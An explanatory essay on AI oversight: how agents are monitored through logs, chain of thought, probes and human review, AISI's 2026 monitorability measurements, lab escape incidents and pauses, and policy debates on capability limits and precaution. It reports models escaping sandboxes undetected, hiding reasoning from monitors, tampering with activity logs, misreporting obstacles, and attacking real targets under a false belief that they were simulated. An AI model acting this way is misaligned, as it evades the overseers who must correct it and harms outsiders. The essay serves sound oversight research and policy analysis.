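The simplest way to monitor an agent is to record its actions, such as the commands it runs and the messages it sends. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report for AISI by Taylor and colleagues, treats this as the minimum because it works mainly when a harmful action is obviously incriminating. A log is enough to raise the alarm if an agent deletes a company's backups, but if the agent pays a supplier two weeks early, the log doesn't show whether it is earning a discount or helping a fraudster.

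A model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts, can often show whether it is misbehaving. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) report that misbehaving models often write down what they are doing, in phrases such as "Let's sabotage" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor that reads the second phrase can block the payment. *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that the text can be an incomplete account of how the model reached its decision, as long as it lets people identify what they need to know, such as whether an action will cause harm.

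Developers can also look inside the model. As a model works, it produces numbers called activations. A probe is a simple program that researchers train to spot a pattern in these numbers, such as one that tends to appear when the model is deceiving someone. According to Taylor and colleagues, developers are starting to use probes in some products, but more advanced ways of examining a model's workings are still experimental.

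People can review the evidence too, but not much of it. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) cites a researcher who studied how an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, and concluded that agents produce too much activity for people to monitor without using more AI. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one frontier agent now typically monitors another.

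| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | What the agent did | A harmful step can look routine |
| Chain of thought | What the agent is planning, and why | The text may leave out or misstate the reasons |
| Signals inside the model | Warning patterns that never appear in the text | Only simple methods are ready for regular use |
| Human review | Whether an action was acceptable in context | People can check only a small share |

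OpenAI combines all four for the agents it uses internally. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, with people responding at the end. If the four automated layers work in sequence, and each passes on 90% of the bad actions it receives, people will see about 66% of them (0.9⁴). Adding layers reduces the false alarms people have to handle, but gives a bad action more chances to be missed.

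### Why models write their reasoning down

Chain of thought is unusually useful for monitoring because current models need it for hard problems. Korbak and colleagues trace this need to the transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, which passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each fragment of text. A later layer cannot send its result back to an earlier one, so to keep calculating beyond the last layer, the model has to write something down and read it back in. One pass may be enough for an easy sum, but a long series of dependent steps has to go through the text, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers.

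Models also tend to write out reasoning when the task doesn't require it. Monitors can use this text, but it offers weaker protection because a change in training could remove it. Even when a model has to write out some of its reasoning, the text can mislead, since the model might write down the harmless part and keep the rest in its activations.

Developers can damage this source of evidence without meaning to. If they reward a model only for correct answers, its reasoning may drift away from readable English. If they penalise reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good while doing the same things. They could also adopt latent reasoning, where the model reasons in numbers instead of words and might leave nothing to read.

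### More than twenty ways to lose oversight

For the May report, Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, governments, universities and non-profit organisations, reviewed the literature, and did their own analysis. They identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. Some concern chain of thought, and others concern memory. Current agents keep notes in text that people can read, but future ones might store them as numbers or keep changing their own weights between tasks.

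AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the report's findings, says that existing oversight methods still largely work for today's systems. But these methods depend on features of those systems that may not last, and newer methods are not ready to replace them. Developers don't routinely track many of these features, so they might lose some oversight without noticing.

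Taylor and colleagues present these as forecasts. They call a pathway "likely" if they think it has a 55–75% chance of becoming as severe as they describe before AI research is fully automated. The experts disagreed on questions that affect how worrying the forecasts are, including whether monitoring actions would be enough to prevent harm if developers could also block suspicious actions, reverse them or make the agent try again. If it would be enough, losing chain of thought would be a manageable setback; otherwise, developers would need much stronger evidence before release that the model itself was safe.

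### What AISI measured by December

In December 2026 AISI followed up with measurements from its pre-release tests of new models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the features that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The figures come from a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

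The researchers first tested how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any steps. They measured difficulty by how long a strong competition student would probably need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model they had tested before. The times are estimates, and the result may not apply to work other than mathematics. But it matters for the argument for relying on chain of thought, because a model that can do more without writing can also plan more without leaving anything to read.

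They then told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Newer models did this better than older ones, but struggled to sustain it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The test showed what models could do when instructed, but did not measure how often they do it in ordinary use.

In the third experiment, agents tried to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments that limit what an agent can reach. A monitor watched their actions but did not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried. The figure for earlier models was below 15%. The newest model AISI tested, code-named DERWENT and from an undisclosed developer, did so in 32%.

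The 45% comes from AISI's tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, and it excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to attempt an escape. Undetected escapes therefore made up 0.45 × 0.36, or about 16%, of all runs. The 16% is arguably more relevant to a company worried about accidents, because refusing is a form of safe behaviour, while the 45% is more relevant to one worried about a model whose refusals somebody has removed. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions, and it might have caught more of the simple ones if it had been able to read the model's reasoning.

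Models also seem to take account of being watched. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. In OpenAI's tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after OpenAI told them about a monitor.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. It saw no sign that the decline would reverse by itself.

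### Trading monitorability for alignment

Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to prepare for this in July 2025. They included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI, though they wrote for themselves, not their employers. They recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), and consider those results when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. A developer considering a design whose reasoning nobody can read should think about whether to go ahead, and explain the decision in the system card if it deploys the model.

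This is weaker than a rule of refusal, because monitorability would be one consideration among several. Korbak and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much monitorability is enough for a given use. They also say that a developer might reasonably accept less of it if supervising a model's reasoning during training made the model slightly harder to monitor but much better aligned, meaning that it acted much more as the developer intended.

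A company can become safer even if its monitor catches a smaller share of misbehaviour. In a hypothetical example, an agent misbehaves in 10 of every 10,000 tasks and the monitor catches nine of those cases. New training reduces misbehaviour to 2 in 10,000 tasks, but the monitor now catches only 75% of cases. Undetected misbehaviour still halves, from 1 in 10,000 tasks to 1 in 20,000.

However, the company sees only the cases its monitor catches, which fall from 9 to 1.5. It would see the same fall if the agent still misbehaved 10 times and the monitor now caught only 15% of the cases. Then 8.5 cases would get through, and the company would be much worse off even though its statistics had improved. To tell which had happened, it would have to plant known misbehaviour and count how much the monitor caught, as in the earlier test of recruiters. A developer that wants to use this exception should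 run that test first, because training that seems to have improved the agent's behaviour may have improved only its explanations.

### Released with less to read

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning was significantly harder to monitor. OpenAI also reported that its agents had tried to alter their own activity records and weaken the monitoring of its internal work. The agents were open about these attempts in their reasoning, and the evaluation organisation METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with that reasoning.

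OpenAI told Mills that Astra wrote out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but that this was unintentional. The Information had reported that a new technique for improving performance might be responsible, which OpenAI disputes. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, one of Korbak's co-authors, told reporters that he expected models' thoughts to become even harder to monitor.

Within three months, OpenAI reported that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the system card, which also reported that the new model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet, and released the model.

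There is a reasonable case for that decision. According to Mowshowitz, monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch individual attempts at sabotage or escape, so OpenAI had not lost the ability to supervise the model. It also disclosed the decline in monitorability, as Korbak and colleagues had recommended. But the exception for better alignment does not help OpenAI, because it found that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests. Customers got a more capable model in return for the lost monitorability.

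Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions. If developers compare each model only with the one before, they can justify each release and still end up with a model that nobody can monitor. As with a series of open-weight releases, an approver could guard against this by also comparing each new model with one from a fixed date.

### What Mythos 5 did in AISI's tests

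Anthropic has restricted Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of users, which limits who can misuse the model but doesn't ensure that the model will behave. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, as it normally did at the time, and Anthropic's safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

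One run included an attempted supply-chain attack, tampering with something that other people's software depends on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise to find out why. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and its justifications were invalid. In many cases it attacked even though, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. Other companies' models did similar things, though less prominently.

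This is a problem for anyone who relies on chain of thought, because the reasoning was visible, yet a monitor that read "these people are simulated" might well accept the claim and let the attack go ahead. To reject it, the monitor would need evidence from outside the model about who the targets were.

According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 runs of hacking tests for similar incidents and disclosed three in which models had escaped a sandbox that a testing partner had misconfigured. Two of the affected companies had not noticed until Anthropic told them. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

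### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI also paused some of its training twice. The first pause came in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI improved its security, but not enough, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026).

On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training to look up information got past its sandbox's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its newest models, along with any other runs in which they used tools. It said it would abandon the agent's training run and start a new one with more measures to improve alignment.

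Monitoring worked reasonably well here, but intervention was the weak point. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. A person saw the alert only after 18 minutes, long enough for an agent as fast as the one in the earlier recruitment example, at 3,000 actions an hour, to take 900 actions.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out the later restrictions, which deal mainly with that delay. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) explains that OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway. OpenAI can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, enough time for the recruitment agent to take about 29 actions. The automatic stop is probably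 the more important change, because the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

The pause resembles a refusal over supervision, since OpenAI stopped work that it could not reliably contain and resumed after strengthening its containment. It is not a pure example, because an agent had escaped. The pause covered only OpenAI's internal work, while ChatGPT and the models the company already sold stayed available. OpenAI alone decided when to stop and when it was safe to start again.

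### The argument for not building some agents at all

All of these decisions assume that developers can build a model first and then find out whether anyone can supervise it. Cohen, Kolt and their co-authors, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, reject that assumption for one kind of system in their 2024 article in *Science*. Their concern is agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people do, especially ones that developers train by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act in whatever way earns the most reward. The argument goes roughly like this:

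1. An agent that maximises reward over a long period does better if nobody can withhold the reward. If it plans much better than people, it therefore has an incentive to deceive them and take them out of the loop when it gets the chance.
2. An agent that capable can probably tell when people are testing it, and does best by behaving well until they have finished.
3. Dangerous agents will therefore pass the tests along with safe ones, so a pass tells an approver very little.
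4. A test realistic enough to fool the agent would have to give it a real opportunity to escape, which would make the test itself dangerous.
5. If such an agent did escape, people might never regain control, so they could not approve it and correct the mistake later.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

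To illustrate the third step, suppose there is a 10% chance that a new agent is dangerous, and that safe agents pass a test 95% of the time. If dangerous agents pass only 5% of the time, a pass reduces the chance of danger to about 0.6%. If they recognise the test and also pass 95% of the time, the chance stays at 10% however many such tests the developer runs.

The second of the five steps has gained the most support since 2024. In nearly every run of one test, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation, and agents wrote less when they knew about a monitor. The first step has much less support. Mythos 5 harmed outsiders while trying to finish an exercise, which is serious but is not evidence of a long-term plan to escape human control. The case also counts somewhat against the third step, because the model misbehaved while reasoning that it was in a simulation. Tests can still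 uncover dangerous behaviour in current models, including models that suspect a test. Cohen and colleagues could fairly reply that their argument concerns agents that plan far better than these, and that such an agent would avoid attacking during an exercise.

One objection is that nobody can say where the line is. A chess program plans better than any person, but only at chess. An agent that runs a warehouse for a year plans over a long period, but perhaps no better than the manager it replaced. Legislators could respond by setting cautious limits based on things they can measure, such as the computing power used in training and whether the developer rewarded the agent for results that took weeks to arrive. These limits would rule out some harmless agents. That is tolerable if the limits are roughly right, but it gives developers a reason to argue about every case near them.

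Enforcement would be difficult too. One country can ban these agents while another builds them, and a developer might secretly train a permitted model further for long-term planning. But large training runs need data centres full of specialised chips, which governments can find and control much more easily than copies of a finished model. That advantage will shrink if the same abilities become cheaper to train.

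The ban would also give up the benefits these agents could bring, such as managing years of medical research. Cohen and colleagues would ban only these agents, so a laboratory could still use a model to suggest experiments and have people decide which to run. But customers increasingly want agents that work for longer without help, so the ban may cover some of the most valuable products. Whether that loss is acceptable depends mostly on how strongly one believes the first and fifth steps.

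The crux for many people who work on AI oversight is probably whether developers can control an agent they don't trust. If a monitor can block every seriously harmful action, an approver has less need to know what the agent would do without the monitor. AISI's sandbox results give this view some support, since the monitor caught almost all of the complicated escapes, but they are weak evidence about an agent that plans much better than the monitor. A reliable way of reading a model's aims from its activations would also undermine the argument for the ban, because it would not depend on how the agent behaved during a test. The ban therefore makes most sense as a rule that lasts until somebody develops such a method.

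### Limits that labs would set themselves

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a milder proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may become relative to people. Passing each limit would require proof of adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

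Both proposals would stop developers from going further until they could show that doing so was safe. But Cohen and colleagues want governments to ban a particular kind of agent, and they doubt that tests could ever justify lifting the ban. Altman and Brockman want labs to agree on limits among themselves, and expect to pass each one eventually. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the agreement.

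They did suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, in this case after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's uncertainty about the next fragment of text is, on average, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely options. Developers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

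*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) gives the loss of OpenAI's models as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when they began to solve open mathematical problems. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1.

In his reply of 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A lab could therefore see a limit coming. Loss is also harder for a model to fake than good behaviour, because labs measure it before the training that turns the model into an agent.

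But Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks loss alone would make a poor limit. Pretraining loss does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, gives the loss of four OpenAI models alongside their scores on Anthropic's own index of capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
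|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If labs had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.90, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. The index belongs to one of OpenAI's competitors, but Kaplan found the same problem in Anthropic's models. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140.

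His second objection is that labs could manipulate the figure by changing their training data or the test's format. Each lab also measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast the labs' figures are falling but not the figures themselves. A common limit of 0.70 would therefore mean something different at each company.

Kaplan's remaining objection is the most serious. If labs limited only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Korbak and colleagues had warned that more reinforcement learning could make a model's reasoning harder to read, and Cohen and colleagues worry about this kind of training most. A limit adopted to keep models monitorable could therefore lead labs to build models that are harder to monitor.

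Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research. If the purpose of the first limit is to stop when people can no longer monitor models, it makes sense to measure evasion directly. But a model that recognises the test could hide how well it can evade monitors, so labs would still need something like loss as a check.

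He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the labs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give such evaluators access comparable to its own risk assessors', so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. This would fill part of the gap that Altman and Brockman left, although an evaluator who can report a breach may have no power to stop it. AISI has the expertise to do this work, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

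## What the cases share, and whether the principle stifles innovation

A refusal over supervision should last only until somebody provides the missing supervision, so it matters who can provide it. The maker of natalizumab could track the patients who took it, but a Russian electronics firm could not make its government admit American inspectors. The table compares the main cases in which approvers, or companies themselves, held something back at least partly because people could not supervise it.

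| Case | What people could not see or do | Why not | Who could fix it | Temporary? | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natalizumab, 2005–06 | See which patients were getting a rare brain infection | The harm took years to appear, and nobody tracked every patient | The company and doctors | Yes, about 15 months | Compulsory tracking and more trial data |
| Binance Markets, from 2021 | See which companies ran the group's website and served UK customers | The firm would not or could not say | Binance | The FCA set no end date | Nothing by August 2021, although the firm had met every requirement |
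| Spot bitcoin funds, 2017–24 | See who was trading on foreign bitcoin exchanges | Stock exchanges could not get those records | Other markets and their regulators | Yes, nearly seven years | A court ruling and new evidence on prices |
| Libra, 2019–22 | See how many countries would oversee one currency | No single authority was in charge | The developers and several governments | No formal refusal | The developers sold the project |
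| Chinese buyers of American goods, 2022 | See what the buyers did with the goods | Inspections ran late | The Chinese government | Yes, for those that passed | Completed inspections |
| Russian buyers of American goods, 2022 | See what the buyers did with the goods | Their government blocked inspections | The Russian government | No end date | Nothing: they went onto a stricter list |
| Pathogen research in poorly supervised countries, from 2025 | See whether laboratories worked safely | Weak national oversight | The laboratory or its government | Yes, outside "countries of concern" | An assessment of the laboratory's own oversight |
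| OpenAI's training runs, September 2026 | Stop an escaped agent quickly | The kill switch failed | OpenAI | Yes | Stronger containment, in OpenAI's own judgment |

Refusals tended to end sooner when the applicant could supply what was missing. The bitcoin funds took nearly seven years partly because American stock exchanges could not make foreign markets hand over customer records. Binance is the exception, since it could probably have answered the FCA's main questions.

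Not every refusal ended because supervision improved. A court pushed the SEC into reconsidering bitcoin funds, and Libra's developers gave up. Most of the approvers also had another reason to refuse, such as the deaths from natalizumab or Binance's unused licence, so these cases are weak evidence of what would happen if approvers applied the rule by itself. The Russian buyers come closest to refusing over supervision alone.

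The table also leaves out every product dropped at the planning stage because approval looked unlikely. People who think the rule stifles innovation worry most about those products, and nobody has a list of them.

### A simple model of waiting

Suppose an approver can release an AI agent now, with no monitoring, or wait while the developer builds some. The agent is harmful with probability *p*. Over a useful life of *T* months, a good agent yields a benefit of *B* a month and a bad one does harm of *H* a month. Monitoring takes *w* months to build, and once it exists, people can stop a bad agent after *D* months of use. On average, the two choices are worth:

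Releasing now: (1 − *p*)*BT* − *pHT*

Waiting: (1 − *p*)*B*(*T* − *w*) − *pHD*

Waiting gives up *w* months of benefit from a good agent and saves *T* − *D* months of harm from a bad one. It is the better choice when

*pH*(*T* − *D*) > (1 − *p*)*Bw*

Say there is a 5% chance that the agent is bad, its useful life is 60 months, monitoring takes 12 months to build, and people then need 2 months to stop a bad agent. If the benefit of a good agent counts as 1 a month, the results are:

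| Harm per month from a bad agent | Release now | Wait for monitoring | Refuse for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51 | 45.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 27 | 44.6 | 0 |
| 20 | −3 | 43.6 | 0 |

Waiting gives up 11.4 in benefits, however much harm a bad agent would do. It becomes worthwhile when a bad agent's monthly harm is about four times a good agent's monthly benefit.

If the monitoring never arrives, waiting becomes permanent refusal, which has a value of zero. Releasing the agent unmonitored is better than permanent refusal when the monthly harm is 2 or 10, and worse only when it is above 19, because the agent then does more harm than good on average.

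Approvers rarely know whether monitoring will become available. With a monthly harm of 10, an approver who will refuse permanently if monitoring doesn't arrive within a year should wait only if the chance that it will is above about 61%. An approver who would instead release the agent unmonitored after a year needs a chance of only about 23%, because the remaining 48 months would still be worth 21.6. Releasing the agent unmonitored breaks the rule, but the comparison shows how much of the loss from refusing comes from never reconsidering.

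### Harm that happens all at once

The formula assumes that harm builds up month by month, so that stopping a bad agent after two months prevents the other 58 months of harm. It fails if the agent does all its damage at once and irreversibly, for example by publishing a hospital's patient records, because monitoring that detects this two months later prevents none of the harm.

Suppose the event would cause a loss of 2,000 soon after release. Releasing the agent now is worth −43 on average. Waiting a year for monitoring is worse, at −54.4, because the loss is just as likely and a good agent has one less year to be useful. The approver should refuse to release the agent until somebody can prevent the event, even if detection improves.

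Open-weight models raise a similar problem even when the harm is gradual. Nobody can withdraw the copies, so *D* is as long as *T* and the left side of the formula is zero. Delaying publication to build monitoring is pointless because the monitoring cannot stop anything, but a delay may still be worthwhile if it gives testers time to find a danger or defenders time to prepare.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, compares precaution against irreversible harm to buying an option. He argues that regulators who don't know how large or likely such a harm is should give something up now to keep the ability to prevent it later. In the model, the price of the option is the 11.4 in lost benefits. Sunstein proposes a separate principle for catastrophes, under which regulators would take special precautions against the worst case.

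An article in Lawfare applies a version of this to AI. It recommends "maximin" (choosing the policy with the best worst outcome) when a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe and nobody can properly quantify the costs and benefits. Without the limit to catastrophes, maximin would have an approver permanently refuse every agent, even one that could do only minor harm, because in the model the worst outcome of permanent refusal is always zero and the worst outcome of any release is a loss.

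### Where the numbers come from

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to this whole way of deciding. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis. Car insurers can count past accidents and poker players can calculate odds from the deck, but forecasters of AI risk have no comparable events or precise models, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

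The model's result is sensitive to the chance that the agent is bad. With a monthly harm of 10, waiting is better if that chance is above about 2%. An approver needs only a good reason to think that it is above or below 2%. For an agent that pays invoices, a trial and some fraud statistics might provide one. For an agent that might escape human control, one reasonable person might estimate 0.1% and another 10%, and the calculation will not settle their disagreement.

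Gradual adoption is also an option, between waiting and full release. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), models a society that learns about a technology's dangers over time, and finds that adoption should be gradual. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a related finding by Koh and Sanguanmoo that a speed limit that adapts to new information gives the best worst-case guarantee.

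*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of companies adopting AI, adds that a company that only waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about using the technology. Suppose the developer in the example gives the unmonitored agent to 10% of customers, and what it learns cuts the time to build monitoring from 12 months to nine. With a monthly harm of 10, the value of waiting rises from 44.6 to about 47.9, mainly because the full release comes three months earlier. Such a pilot works only if the harm grows with the number of users, so it would not work for an agent that can copy itself elsewhere, which could spread from a single customer.

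### Who should get the benefit of the doubt?

Adam Thierer has spent much of his career defending what he calls permissionless innovation, the idea that people should not need prior approval to create things. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he describes the precautionary alternative as a "mother, may I" approach. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) criticizes precaution for treating innovation as "guilty until proven innocent". According to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, Thierer would let experiments go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and would use targeted laws against specific abuses.

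The comparison with a criminal trial is weak. Courts presume innocence because punishing an innocent person is a grave wrong, but a company that must add a log before selling an agent is not being punished. Thierer's more practical argument, for using the law against specific abuses, depends on supervision. If an agent sends money through other agents that keep no records, the victim's lawyer may never learn who was responsible. Permissionless innovation therefore requires at least that someone can reconstruct what happened, and Thierer could consistently support requiring companies to keep logs.

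Sunstein (2003) makes a more fundamental objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. He accepts weak forms of precaution, which let regulators act before they are certain of a harm. Strong forms require strict controls on anything that could plausibly be dangerous, however thin the evidence and however much the controls cost. Sunstein calls this "paralyzing" because doing nothing also creates risks. For example, approving a drug may poison patients, but refusing it may leave them to die of the disease, so the strong principle forbids both.

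A rule against unsupervisable deployments mostly escapes this problem. An approver can usually find out whether people will be able to see what an agent does and stop it, and can decide on that basis, but the decision may still be wrong. Sunstein explains that people find precaution attractive partly because they notice losses from something new more than the benefits they forgo, and partly because they overlook the wider effects of regulation. An approver who looks only at the agent's missing log could likewise forget that the clerks it would replace also pay forged invoices.

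Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify a public warning, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. An approver can similarly match an agent's permissions to how well it can be supervised, for example by letting an agent with a partial log make small payments but not large ones. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) recommends a narrower permitted use where the evidence does not support a broader one. For example, good evidence that a system can detect a diabetic eye disease in photographs supports using it for detection, but using it to guide treatment would need further evidence.

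### Lost benefits

The most obvious harm of refusal is that people go without something useful. Google's *Recommendations for Regulating AI* argues that regulators should compare an AI system with the way people do the job now, flaws included. If an imperfect system does better at a life-saving task, refusing to use it may be irresponsible. This argument is sound, though Google sells AI and benefits from it. The American drug lag of the 1960s shows that a regulator's caution can harm patients.

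The history of encryption should worry supporters of the rule even more. In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the US government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it to hide their messages from the police. The government imposed export controls, proposed that all encryption include a way in for the government, and investigated a programmer for releasing encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

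The government's complaint was about supervision, and a strict rule would have supported it. But encryption is useful because outsiders cannot read the messages. An approver should therefore ask who needs to supervise what. A bank can test its encryption software, see whether it works and replace it if it doesn't, without the police needing to read its customers' messages. An approver who insists that the state be able to watch every user will refuse many products that their users can supervise themselves.

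Refusal can also leave people with less supervision than before. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by the AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to advance very fast. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and argues that this happened largely without hospitals' involvement. If a hospital refuses an official AI system because the system's logs are inadequate, its doctors may use a public chatbot instead, which gives the hospital no logs at all. British customers likewise kept using Binance's website after the FCA restricted Binance's local firm. Before refusing, an approver should find out what people will use instead.

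### Learning only through use

People learn some things about a product only by using it. AEI, an American think tank, gives the example of early rules that required a man with a flag to accompany each locomotive on the road. People got used to slow locomotives, and when the rules ended, more people were hurt because they did not realise how fast the machines could go and failed to get out of the way. AEI thinks hasty regulation of AI could prevent useful learning in the same way.

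The natalizumab case supports part of this argument, but doctors learned which patients were most at risk because the drug's use was tracked. Without those records, they would have learned much less from the same treatment.

The locomotive example is better as a warning about unrealistic pilots. If an employer tests an agent on ten easy invoices a day, its staff may conclude that they can supervise it, then fall behind when it handles 2,000. A good pilot keeps the work realistic but limits the damage the agent can do, for example by giving it a full day's invoices and holding every payment for 24 hours. Google wants companies to be free, within existing law, to run confidential pilots before any formal risk assessment. That is reasonable for an early prototype, but hard to justify if the agent can send money.

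### An advantage for large firms

Monitoring has fixed costs. If a good system costs $2 million a year to run, a vendor with 1,000 customers can cover it by charging each $2,000, while a vendor with 20 customers would have to charge each $100,000. The small vendor could go out of business even if its agent is better.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the resulting concentration is itself dangerous. If most products rely on the same few models, a flaw in one model affects every product built on it, much as computer worms spread easily when so many people used Microsoft Windows. Researchers outside the leading companies would also have less of the access they need for safety work.

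Regulators may even find a concentrated industry convenient. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that drug-style approval may depend partly on an industry having few enough firms for officials to track. An authority that wants to make AI easier to supervise could therefore unintentionally protect the largest developers from competition.

Large firms lost in some of these cases, including Facebook, which could not get Libra approved, and Binance, one of the world's biggest exchanges. Basing requirements on what an agent can do, instead of applying the same ones to every vendor, would help small firms. A text assistant with no access to money would not need the $2 million system. For agents that do need one, several vendors could share a monitoring service, or the authority could publish a standard log format that any of them can use. Sharing reduces the cost but brings back some of the danger of a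 common flaw, because an attacker who learns to fool a shared monitor can fool it everywhere it is used.

### A pretext for officials

"We cannot supervise this" is a convenient excuse for an official who wants to block a product for some other reason. Sunstein gives the example of European farmers who appealed to precaution to keep out American competitors, who were more likely to grow genetically modified crops.

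Kapoor and Narayanan describe three features that make an intervention "extraordinary" and therefore in need of stronger justification. It acts on expected harm instead of demonstrated harm, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of government. The bitcoin refusals had the first two, since the SEC kept funds out over the risk that somebody else might manipulate the market. But the SEC followed a normal process and published its reasons, so Grayscale could show a court that they were inconsistent. The order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 is more troubling on this measure, because officials acted quickly under export powers and gave the company little explanation.

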